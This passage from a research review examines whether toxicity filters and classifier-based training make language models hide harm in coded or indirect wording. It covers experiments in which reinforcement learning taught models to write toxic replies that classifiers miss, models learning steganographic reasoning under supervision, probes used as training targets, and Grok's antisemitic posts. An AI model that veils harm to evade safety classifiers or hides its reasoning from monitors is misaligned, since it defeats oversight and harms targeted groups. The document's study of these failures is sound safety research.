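The models in these experiments are now old, but the pattern persists. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied two word lists and two classifiers to web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words accounted for 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged a sample and would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged text. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this is not their error rate on the web.

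### When the filter also grades the model

Suppose a model reproduced the surviving documents in the count above in exact proportion. A safety report that used the filter's classifier and threshold would show a toxicity rate of zero. The true rate would be 165 in 94,215, or about one in 570, and nearly half of those toxic documents would use coded language.

Models trained on filtered data recombine what they have learned, so their measured toxicity doesn't fall to zero. But when Perspective both filters the data and grades the model, the grade can't reveal the kinds of harm that the filter missed. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as amplification, because the grading confirms an error that the filtering introduced. They conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of whatever it evaluates.

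Welbl and colleagues knew of the problem. They also tested a method that filtered the model's finished outputs, and for this they used a separate BERT classifier so that Perspective would not do both jobs. For the training data they chose Perspective because it came closest to the target of the automatic evaluation. Their human ratings show some of the consequences:

- Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most were false alarms.
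- Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay".
- The correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one. With the separate BERT classifier, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.54.

One explanation for the last result is that filtering removed much of the toxicity that Perspective detects, so its mistakes made up a larger share of the high scores. The correlations are only suggestive, because they rest on about 300 texts per model. They also mainly show false alarms. People who know the codes would have to read low-scoring output to find what the classifier missed.

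Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective both to filter training data and to score the models' output, so their finding that filtered models write less toxic text is partly circular. This circularity doesn't affect their finding that filtered models are worse at recognising toxicity, because the labels in those tests came from other sources.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs to see toxicity to recognise it, seeing more might also make its own toxicity easier to suppress. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained each version twice, using the same amount of C4 (roughly 20 billion tokens) and adding 4chan posts in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent, in five-point steps.

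Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max_{j≠i} |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may likewise overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would damage them.

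The researchers trained small classifiers, called activation probes, to recognise toxic text from Olmo-1B's internal activations. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one trained with none (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The increase is small, but more of the model's individual components yielded high accuracy. These results show that toxicity became easier to read from the activations, but they do not directly show that the direction representing toxicity overlapped less with other directions, as it did in the toy model.

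The researchers then detoxified the models, mainly by steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They also tried a written instruction and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each cell in the table gives the toxicity of continuations of ToxiGen texts, then of RealToxicityPrompts (both from 0 to 100), then the loss on ordinary text. Lower is better for all three.

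| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. Strong steering also raised its loss more, to 3.23, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates its advantage. Even with weak steering, though, it had a lower ToxiGen score than the strongly steered C4 model, at a much lower loss. The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan data, and beyond that the steered models became more toxic again.

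### Whether this argues against filtering

The experiment gives developers who plan to detoxify a model later a reason to doubt that removing more toxic text is always better. It is weaker evidence against filtering in general. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic, which matters if developers release a model that users can run that way. The C4 data had already passed through the word list, so the study measured the effect of adding a concentrated source of abuse to filtered text, not the effect of leaving ordinary web text unfiltered. The models with 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, and the main comparison includes no model trained with the same amount of harmless forum posts instead.

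Perspective scored all of these outputs. The added posts came from 4chan's politics board, where the company-name code of 2016 had become part of the vocabulary, so the models had probably seen both coded and plain hate. If steering replaced some plain hate with coded hate, the toxicity scores would have fallen even though that hate remained. Nothing in the study suggests this happened, but the scores can't rule it out.

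In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39 per cent of the sentences in a small training collection were toxic or hateful. Deleting them significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. As a control for the amount of text, deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing the toxic text.

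Filtering seems to work even better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge after researchers tampered with the models. The paper says that filtering has not given lasting protection against toxicity, and suggests that it works better on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small number of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text token by token, which harmed other abilities less than deleting whole documents. They found that developers could still align the filtered models in the medical domain. Developers therefore do not always need to train a model on unwanted material to control how it handles the subject, though medical knowledge is a very different target from a tendency to insult people.

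### Coded text in filtered data

No study seems to have measured how much coded language survives a toxicity filter, or how often models trained on filtered data produce it. When a filter misses coded language more often than overt toxicity, coded language must make up a larger share of the toxic text that remains, but the size of that increase in any real collection is unknown.

Stranisci and colleagues come closest to measuring what remains after filtering. They ran MD-Judge, a language model trained to label unsafe text, on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. It placed 2,948 of them, about 1 per cent, in its category for toxicity and harmful representation of groups. The study doesn't separate coded sentences from others. Many of MD-Judge's labels may also be wrong, since the two students would have kept 91 per cent of the text flagged by it and two similar models.

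Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that explicit and implicit toxicity in model outputs both fell by up to ten times compared with models that had no detoxification. They selected training text by its estimated influence on a model's toxic behaviour, a method related to Han and Tsvetkov's search for mislabelled insults. This could in principle catch a document with a low toxicity score. But implicit toxicity often involves no code, so a fall in implicit toxicity doesn't establish that coded language fell too.

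Some developers may prefer to rewrite toxic text rather than remove it, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes, because rewriting preserves more of the useful content. But rewriting can also produce coded harm. If a sentence demeans a group and the rewrite keeps its meaning in milder words, the result is a euphemism with a lower toxicity score. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* also tested rewriting, using a language model instructed to preserve meaning, and bias fell surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases, but the harm may also have survived in politer words.

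Filtering might also leave a model less able to interpret coded language, though this too is untested. A page that explains a dog whistle often quotes open abuse, so a toxicity filter may delete the explanation and keep posts that merely use the expression. If *Deep Ignorance* is right that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in few documents, losing those pages could matter a good deal.

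In a direct test, informed judges would label random samples from a collection before and after filtering, and from the output of models trained on each version. The samples would have to be large, because in the invented count, 10,000 surviving documents would contain only about eight examples of coded harm.

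## Do models trained against a toxicity classifier learn to write in code?

Developers can use a toxicity score to filter text that people have already written, but they can also use it in training to reinforce whatever lowers the score of the model's own writing. Dropping an insult lowers the score, but rewording it may too. The few relevant experiments suggest that a toxicity penalty alone mainly reduces harm, and that hidden harm grows when something else in training rewards harmful content.

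### What the reward favours

Suppose that training gives each text y a reward

r(y) = u(y) − λ s(y).

Here u(y) measures how well the text does its task, s(y) is its toxicity score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares three possible replies when λ is 1, using invented numbers. Every reply gets 0.5 for doing the task, and in the last column harmful content adds another 0.5.

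| Reply | Toxicity score | Reward if harm adds nothing | Reward if harm adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, plain | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Harmful, coded | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If harmful content adds nothing to the reward, a harmless reply scores highest, because leaving an insult out avoids more of the toxicity penalty than putting it in code does, and loses no reward. If harmful content does add reward, a coded reply scores highest, because it gets the extra reward and only a small part of the penalty.

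More generally, let g be the amount that harm adds, and let s_c and s_h be the scores of the coded and the harmless reply. The coded reply earns more than the harmless one if

g > λ (s_c − s_h).

In the example, this is true until λ reaches about 3.3, so a strong enough penalty makes the harmless reply best again. But if the code scores as low as harmless text, no penalty based on that score can make the harmless reply best, which is a simple case of Goodhart's law.

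Few developers would deliberately reward harm, but u could still reward it if raters prefer a joke at some group's expense to a dull answer, or a reply that agrees with a hateful user to one that objects. Training can reinforce a coded reply only if the model sometimes writes one and whoever judges the task understands the code, since harm that the judge can't recognise gets no extra reward.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

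In the training described so far, a model learns to predict text that somebody else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, a program assigns a reward to it, and training makes highly rewarded texts more likely. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used this to detoxify a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

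1. The model continues an opening from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. A toxicity classifier, trained on about 1.8 million of Jigsaw's rated comments, judges the finished text and supplies the reward.
3. A program subtracts the reward for the text that the model would have written by always choosing the likeliest next word. If the difference is positive, training makes the sampled text more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.
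4. A further penalty keeps the model close to the original GPT-2, so that its writing stays fluent.

Faal and colleagues designed the classifier to be less biased against the names of social groups, and they report less toxicity than with earlier methods. But they measured toxicity automatically, so their results can't show whether harm remained in wording that a classifier would miss.

The penalty in the fourth step has a useful mathematical consequence. If π₀ is the original model, π the trained one, and β the strength of this penalty, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The ideal solution is

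π(y) = π₀(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is only a toxicity penalty, r(y) = −λ s(y), the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor that shrinks as its score rises. This is a gradual version of a filter, applied to what the model would have written.

A hypothetical model's output is 90 per cent harmless, 9 per cent harmful in plain words and 1 per cent harmful in code. With the scores from the table and λ/β equal to 5, ideal training changes these shares to about 99.3, 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. As in the filtering example, coded harm makes up more of the remaining harm (almost four fifths, up from a tenth), although the amount of it halves. It would become more common than before training only if it scored lower than most of what the model writes. With a score of 0.02, which is below the average for harmless text,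 it would rise from 1 to about 1.3 per cent of the output.

Real training only approximates this solution. A change that makes one insult less likely also alters the probabilities of other texts. It may move the model towards a veiled version of the insult or away from the subject altogether, and only an experiment can show which happens.

### An experiment with the penalty and without it

The closest experiment is in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023). Wen, Ke and colleagues deliberately rewarded a language model for toxic replies that classifiers miss, to test whether it could produce them. They first trained Meta's LLaMA-13B to imitate implicitly toxic replies by GPT-3.5-turbo. The messages it replied to came from BAD, a dataset in which crowd-workers tried to provoke chatbots into saying something toxic.

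Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two signals. One was a reward model, a second language model they had trained to score implicitly toxic replies above both openly toxic and harmless ones. The other was a penalty proportional to the probability of "toxic" according to a classifier trained on BAD. They left out each signal in turn to see what it contributed.

Three annotators, all students of English, judged the replies to 311 test messages. Five classifiers then labelled the toxic replies: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, the BAD classifier, a similar one trained on ToxiGen, and an older OpenAI language model, Davinci-003. The first two columns of figures in the table are from the paper, and multiplying them gives the last two. The miss rate is an average over the five classifiers.

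| Training | Toxic replies | Miss rate | Toxic and caught, share of all replies | Toxic and missed, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.0% | 76.7% | 12.6% | 41.4% |
| Then classifier penalty only | 20.9% | 86.3% | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Then reward for implicit toxicity only | 54.6% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 44.6% |
| Then both | 58.8% | 86.6% | 7.9% | 50.9% |

The penalty alone reduced toxic replies by 61 per cent. It reduced those that the classifiers caught by about 77 per cent, so anyone who relied on the classifiers would have overestimated the improvement. But it also reduced those that the classifiers missed, by 56 per cent. If the model had mainly learnt to turn plain insults into veiled ones, missed replies would have increased. The miss rate rose, as one would expect from the filter-like solution, which removes the most detectable harm first.

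With both signals, annotators judged slightly more replies toxic, but the classifiers caught 37 per cent fewer toxic replies. The share of all replies that were toxic but missed by the classifiers rose from 41 to 51 per cent. A developer who tracked only the classifiers' verdicts would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

The difference between 168 toxic replies after imitation and 183 after training with both signals could easily be random. The miss rate of 86.3 per cent for the penalty alone is based on only 65 toxic replies, so it has a margin of error of up to about 8 points either way. The drop from 168 toxic replies after imitation to 65 with the penalty alone is far too large to be chance.

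The change in miss rate also varied widely among the five classifiers. With both signals, the BAD classifier's miss rate rose from 64 to 90 per cent, while the other four rose by about 6 points on average. More than half of the increase in the overall average therefore came from BAD, which had supplied the penalty. Perspective's miss rate could barely rise, since it had already missed 97 per cent of the toxic replies after imitation alone. As with filtering, checking a model with a different classifier from the one used in training reveals more, unless the second classifier already misses such harm.

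Wen and colleagues also varied the penalty's strength with both signals present. After a moderate increase, toxic replies escaped detection more often, but toxicity did not become much rarer. A very strong penalty reduced toxicity substantially, as expected from the incentive argument when coded harm still scores somewhat higher than harmless text.

This is an imperfect test of ordinary detoxification because the model had already learnt to write implicitly toxic replies before the penalty began. An ordinary model would presumably write more plain abuse, which a penalty can remove easily, and would have less practice in veiling it. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because miss rates rose with size among the models the team trained, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and current models are more capable than any of these. The best classifiers have improved too, and the experiment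 provides little evidence about which have improved more.

### Veiled harm that anyone can read

Most of the replies that escaped detection used indirect language rather than a secret code. The team counted the devices in the trained model's toxic replies to a sample of 50 messages. Sarcasm made up 35 per cent of the devices, roundabout wording 27 per cent, euphemism 19 per cent and pointed contrasts 13 per cent. The rest were metaphors and rhetorical questions. When asked about unequal pay, for example, the model said that it wasn't discrimination, "it's just biology". An attentive reader can see what this implies about women without any special knowledge.

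The reward explains why. GPT-3.5-turbo had sorted the reward model's example replies into implicitly toxic, openly toxic and harmless, so any harm it couldn't recognise counted as harmless. In a preliminary test it had recognised only 69 per cent of its own toxic replies, and nearly 30 per cent of the replies it labelled harmless were implicitly toxic. Training therefore favoured wording that the BAD classifier missed but GPT-3.5-turbo recognised as toxic. A dog whistle or private code that neither could detect would have earned no more reward than harmless text. A judge from the group that uses a code could have rewarded it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

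Training a new classifier on such replies helped a lot. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the trained LLaMA, to the BAD training data. The recall, or share of toxic replies caught, was as follows.

| Classifier | BAD test set | GPT-3.5-turbo's replies | Trained LLaMA's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAD classifier | 75% | 36% | 10% |
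| Retrained, without the trained LLaMA's replies | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Retrained on everything | 78% | 82% | 79% |

The middle row shows that a classifier trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's replies, and on none of the trained LLaMA's, still caught 72 per cent of the LLaMA's replies. This suggests that reinforcement learning had not led the model to produce entirely new kinds of toxic reply. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for these classifiers, so part of the improvement may come from their labelling more replies toxic, whether or not they are. The team also did not repeat the reinforcement learning against the retrained classifier, which would have shown whether the model could learn to evade it too.

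### The same comparison in Chinese

Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, made a similar comparison in Chinese with a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Before reinforcement learning, 725 of its 1,361 replies (53 per cent) were toxic. After training that only penalised replies a detector classified as toxic, 9.6 per cent were toxic. After training that also rewarded replies for keeping their harmful intent in natural, indirect wording, 77.5 per cent were toxic.

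Kang and colleagues give no miss rate for training with the penalty alone, because they considered the toxic replies too few. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B missed on average 48 per cent of the toxic replies, so about 25 per cent of all replies were both toxic and missed. After training with the penalty alone, only 9.6 per cent of replies were toxic, so the share that was toxic and missed was at most 9.6 per cent, a drop of more than 60 per cent. When training also rewarded harm, the share that was toxic and missed rose to about 46 per cent.

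In both experiments, a penalty alone reduced hidden harm as well as open harm, and hidden harm increased when training rewarded it. The Chinese result is stronger in one respect, because none of the three models used for testing had supplied the penalty.

But Kang and colleagues suggest that the penalty alone may have led to irrelevant, abnormal or nearly meaningless replies. Nonsense gets a low toxicity score as reliably as a polite answer does. In both experiments, training with the penalty alone did not reward useful replies, although it did discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. An ordinary chatbot is also rewarded for being helpful, which would make nonsense a poor strategy but could introduce some of the unintended rewards for harm described above.

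The Chinese team also used its toxic replies to train a detector, which classified an average of 92.0 per cent of texts correctly across five public test sets, compared with 90.8 per cent for a detector trained on a mixture of public data. Unlike Wen's recall figures, these accuracy figures include harmless texts, which made up a third of each test set. The gain was small, and the team's detector did worse than the other on two of the five sets.

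### Implicit toxicity after ordinary detoxification

Neither of these experiments was meant to make a model safer. Among studies that were, the closest evidence comes from Coalson and colleagues, who compared their own method with older ones. They had each version of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, continue every opening 25 times. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Detoxify, trained mostly on open abuse, measured explicit toxicity, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen measured implicit toxicity. The percentages in brackets show the fall relative to the untreated model.

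| Treatment | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Removing training text with listed words | 0.45 (24%) | 0.46 (19%) |
| Removing training text that Detoxify scored above 0.25 | 0.36 (40%) | 0.41 (27%) |
| DPO | 0.43 (27%) | 0.41 (28%) |
| Steering by a reward model during writing | 0.14 (77%) | 0.28 (51%) |
| Coalson and colleagues' method | 0.07 (89%) | 0.23 (59%) |

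Implicit toxicity fell after every treatment, so these results don't suggest that models replaced open abuse with veiled abuse on a large scale. But explicit toxicity fell further in four of the five cases. Steering with a reward model lowers the chance of each word predicted to make the text toxic. This is close to training against a classifier, but it leaves the model itself unchanged. After steering, openings led to implicit toxicity twice as often as to explicit toxicity, whereas before the two were about equally common. DPO reduced both by about the same small proportion.

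These figures are weak evidence about coded language. A classifier trained on ToxiGen can respond to open abuse too, so its score could fall while coded language became more common. In the experiment by Wen and co-workers, one such classifier also missed 75 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies. Because the comparison involved no human judges, it can't distinguish implicit harm that disappeared from implicit harm that neither classifier could recognise.

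A model can sometimes lower its toxicity score by presenting text as a quotation, which is neither a code nor a straightforward removal of harm. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes steering LLaDA-8B, a language model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right, towards less toxic text. The model tended to finish sentences as if they were quotations. Quoting an insult can be less harmful than making one, or it can just repeat the insult, and a toxicity score doesn't show which. The test used only 300 continuations of 15 very toxic openings, so the model may not do this with ordinary text.

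In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a detoxified version of Llama-3.2-3B was better than the original at classifying the tweets in Latent Hatred. This is some evidence against the worry that detoxification makes a model worse at recognising implicit hate. It doesn't show whether the model writes less of it, because a model that recognises euphemisms more reliably could also use them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a model ordinary detoxification training and then had informed judges search its low-scoring output for coded language. Such a study would need to compare three versions of one model: the original, one trained only for its task, and one trained for the same task with a toxicity penalty. The judges would have to report hidden harm as a share of all output, not only of the remaining harm. If 1 per cent of replies contained coded harm to begin with, researchers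 would need about 2,300 replies from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. If the starting rate were 0.1 per cent, they would need about 23,500.

### When the task needs the penalised words

The incentive to reword is strongest when a model can't do its task without the penalised content. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that models penalised for using certain words in their written reasoning learnt to substitute others and kept solving the task in the same way. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that this reasoning stayed legible, and that nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text. A chatbot can usually answer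 a question without insulting anyone, so this kind of substitution should carry over to toxicity only where training rewards the insult itself.

### Open and hidden prejudice after human feedback

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences, either alongside a toxicity score or instead of one. Raters compare replies, and training makes the model's replies more like the ones they prefer. If raters mostly object to open prejudice, this training could reduce open prejudice but not subtler kinds.

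Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models with a method from sociolinguistics. Traditionally, people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers, so any difference in their judgements must come from the accents. To test a language model, researchers give it matched texts in African American English and standard American English and ask what kind of person would say them. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt named the group, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it.

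The models that had received training from human feedback appeared to have the strongest hidden prejudice. They also differed from the others in size, data and age, so the comparison could not show that the feedback was responsible. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained the same model, Llama 3 8B, in several ways and tested it before and after. For a trait t such as "lazy" or "intelligent", they calculated an association score

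q(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [p(t | xᵢ) / p(t | yᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a tweet in African American English, yᵢ is its translation into standard English, and p is the probability that the model gives the trait when describing the writer. A positive score means that the model links the trait more closely to African American English. The published score averages the results of several prompts, because small changes in a prompt can alter the probabilities considerably.

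Three preference-learning methods barely changed the pattern of hidden associations, while associations with explicitly named races changed more. After DPO, for example, the scores for matched tweets rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Scores for nearly every trait, flattering or not, moved by a similar amount, so the model's relative judgements of the two dialects stayed much the same. Ordinary supervised training before preference learning made the associations even harder to change.

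The hidden pattern was also mixed. Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. When the tweets did not match in meaning, though, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs to African American English. Barnhart and colleagues caution that their results for explicitly named races are noisy, because there are only a few words for a racial group, compared with thousands of tweets. On this evidence, human feedback leaves hidden prejudice mostly unchanged.

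A later study, *Aligned but Blind* (2025), found that preference training increased implicit bias. It asked models to pair "black" and "white" with negative words, so that an unbiased model would choose "black" half the time. The model without preference training chose it 64 per cent of the time and the trained model 91 per cent, even though the trained model showed less explicit bias. The trained model's figure was only 38.5 per cent when the prompt contained racial names, but 94 per cent when the prompt presented the words as colours, close to the result for the original, ambiguous prompt. Training apparently made the model read "black" and "white" as colours unless something made race obvious, so its caution about race did not take effect. The results give no sign that the model had learnt to conceal anything.

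*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites further studies in which preference training suppressed open stereotypes but left the underlying associations in place. The preferences used in training may contribute to these associations. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites work in which the reward models for such training often ranked texts in African American English lower and were on average 4 per cent less accurate on them.

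These studies are only an analogy for toxicity training. Their models were rewarded according to human preferences rather than a toxicity classifier, and the studies measured which words a model associates with a group or a dialect. A model can have a strong hidden association and never write a dog whistle. In both cases, though, a measure of open prejudice can improve much more than a measure of hidden prejudice.

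### Dog whistles learnt by imitation

A language model can also write in code because people do. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic remarks. In one reply, it pointed out a surname it took to be Jewish and added a stock phrase that antisemites use to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has just happened. When other users asked what the phrase meant, Grok explained it.

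In a public apology, xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, not the underlying language model itself. It said the change had been active for 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said this led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts.

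If Grok had learnt to use dog whistles to avoid a toxicity penalty, it would probably have used them in place of open hate, but it openly praised Hitler during the same hours. The simpler explanation is that it was imitating users on X and similar posts in its training data. The case is not a clean test, because xAI has not published enough about Grok's training to rule out an earlier toxicity penalty, and the account of the cause comes from the company itself.

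The first row of the table from 2023 is better evidence that imitation alone can teach a model to write toxic text that a classifier misses. At that stage LLaMA-13B had only copied another model's replies, with no reinforcement learning, yet 54 per cent of its own replies were toxic and Perspective missed nearly all of those. A dog whistle in a chatbot's output is therefore weak evidence that training against a classifier put it there. Researchers would have to show that the model used such expressions less often before the training, or that an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty uses them less often.

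## Can probes of a model's internal activations detect coded harm?

An activation probe might detect coded harm that a text classifier misses, but no published experiment seems to have shown this. Researchers have so far trained toxicity probes mostly on openly abusive text, and for some probes the labels came from a toxicity classifier.

### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These are the token's activations at that layer, and they also reflect the tokens before it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input and leaves the language model unchanged. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which a researcher builds as follows:

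1. Run the model on some hundreds of labelled texts and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average them over the T tokens of each text, ā = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · ā + b)).

The probe uses the formula given earlier for a word-based detector, with activations in place of words. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores higher the further its average activation lies in that direction. Averaging is a drawback for detecting coded language because if only one token in 50 carries any sign of the code, that token contributes only a fiftieth of the average.

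Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. With n₁ toxic and n₀ harmless texts,

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where c is 1 if toxic text i scores higher than harmless text j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

A model that can interpret a code may represent its meaning internally, even when the words look harmless. Some evidence from misspellings supports this. According to *From Tokens to Words*, language models combine the fragments of a split word into a representation of the whole word, mostly in their early and middle layers, even when the word contains a typo. If the activations for "stuipd" are close to those for "stupid", a probe trained to detect one should also detect the other.

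Dog whistles are harder for a probe to detect because the model has to retrieve a second meaning that the sentence doesn't require. GPT-3 gave the covert meanings of far more dog whistles when the prompt hinted at a hidden meaning. A probe can use only what the model computes while reading the text, which may be much less than the model could explain if asked.

Even a successful probe may not be detecting harmful meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a low prediction error means that some properties of the activations are correlated with the feature of interest. The probe could be relying on anything that usually accompanies harm in the training texts, such as swearing.

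### Training Gemma against a classifier or a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a language model to write less toxic text and checked whether probes could still detect the toxicity that remained. They used Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, without safety training, because the safety-trained version hardly ever wrote anything toxic. The model replied to toxic comments from the Civil Comments collection.

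To train the probes, they collected 500 of the model's replies, each up to 64 tokens long, and averaged the activations over each reply. A text classifier from the Detoxify family scored the replies, and those scoring 0.5 or more were labeled "toxic". They trained a probe for each layer, found that layer 20 gave the best AUC, and used that layer from then on.

For the main experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A scorer picked the least and most toxic of the five, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. The scorer was the text classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz used the text classifier to measure the share of toxic replies to 100 new comments. They also measured the AUC of two probes not used in the training and of two new probes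 trained on the model's activations after DPO.

| Scorer used in training | Toxic replies | AUC of unused probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model's share of toxic replies was 0.23, so toxicity fell in all three cases. It fell most with the text classifier, which had an advantage because it was also used for the final measurement. The last column shows that toxicity was easiest to detect in the models trained with probes. This is surprising because one would expect a probe to become less reliable once training uses it as a target.

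Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO rewards the model for distinguishing preferred replies from rejected ones, and so for keeping whatever the probe detects. They say that training with a text classifier gives no such incentive, because the model never receives the representations behind the classifier's judgements. But the model doesn't receive the probe's representations either, since DPO trained it only on pairs of texts in every version. The scorers differed only in which texts they picked, so if the result is real, those choices must explain it.

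One possible explanation is that training on pairs chosen by the text classifier removed the clearest cases. The replies that the classifier still called toxic afterwards may have been mostly borderline, with scores just above 0.5. Such replies would be hard for any probe to rank above harmless ones, so the AUC would fall even if the model's internal representation of toxicity had not changed. The paper doesn't report the scores of the remaining toxic replies, which would help to settle this.

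### How much one run can show

Wehner and Fritz ran each version of their experiment once, with one random seed, and warn that the results are noisy. The final toxicity rates correspond to 11, 14 and 15 toxic replies out of 100, so there is no good evidence that the three scorers differed in how much toxicity they removed. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, even the fall from 23 to 15 toxic replies could be due to chance.

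The paper doesn't state how many replies each AUC is based on. If it was these 100, the AUC of 0.770 is based on only 11 toxic replies, so it is uncertain too, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. Its difference from one probe's 0.926 could then easily be chance. The difference from 0.992 is less likely to be sampling error, but another training run might have given a different result.

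The paper's results can vary between runs. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising it for activations that a probe scored as toxic. In the main results, 35 per cent of the model's replies were toxic after training with ten probes, compared with 38 per cent after training without the penalty. An appendix that seems to describe the same settings gives 37 and 40 per cent. These two-point differences are nearly as large as the penalty's three-point benefit in the main results.

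In that second experiment, retrained probes had an AUC of at least 0.957 whether or not training had used a probe. The advantage of probes therefore appeared only with DPO. Training can make some probes unreliable, particularly when it rewards the model for low probe scores.

The ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 replies, also had quite different weights. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. Many different directions evidently rank Gemma's replies about equally well, so none of them can be assumed to be the model's concept of toxicity. Probes that give plain insults similar scores might score coded ones differently, since nothing in their training made those scores match.

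### Labels borrowed from a text classifier

For coded harm, the choice of labels is a more serious limit than the size of the experiment. Wehner and Fritz's probes learned to predict a text classifier's scores. If the classifier scored a veiled insult at 0.1, the reply was labelled harmless in the training data, and a probe that detected the insult counted as wrong.

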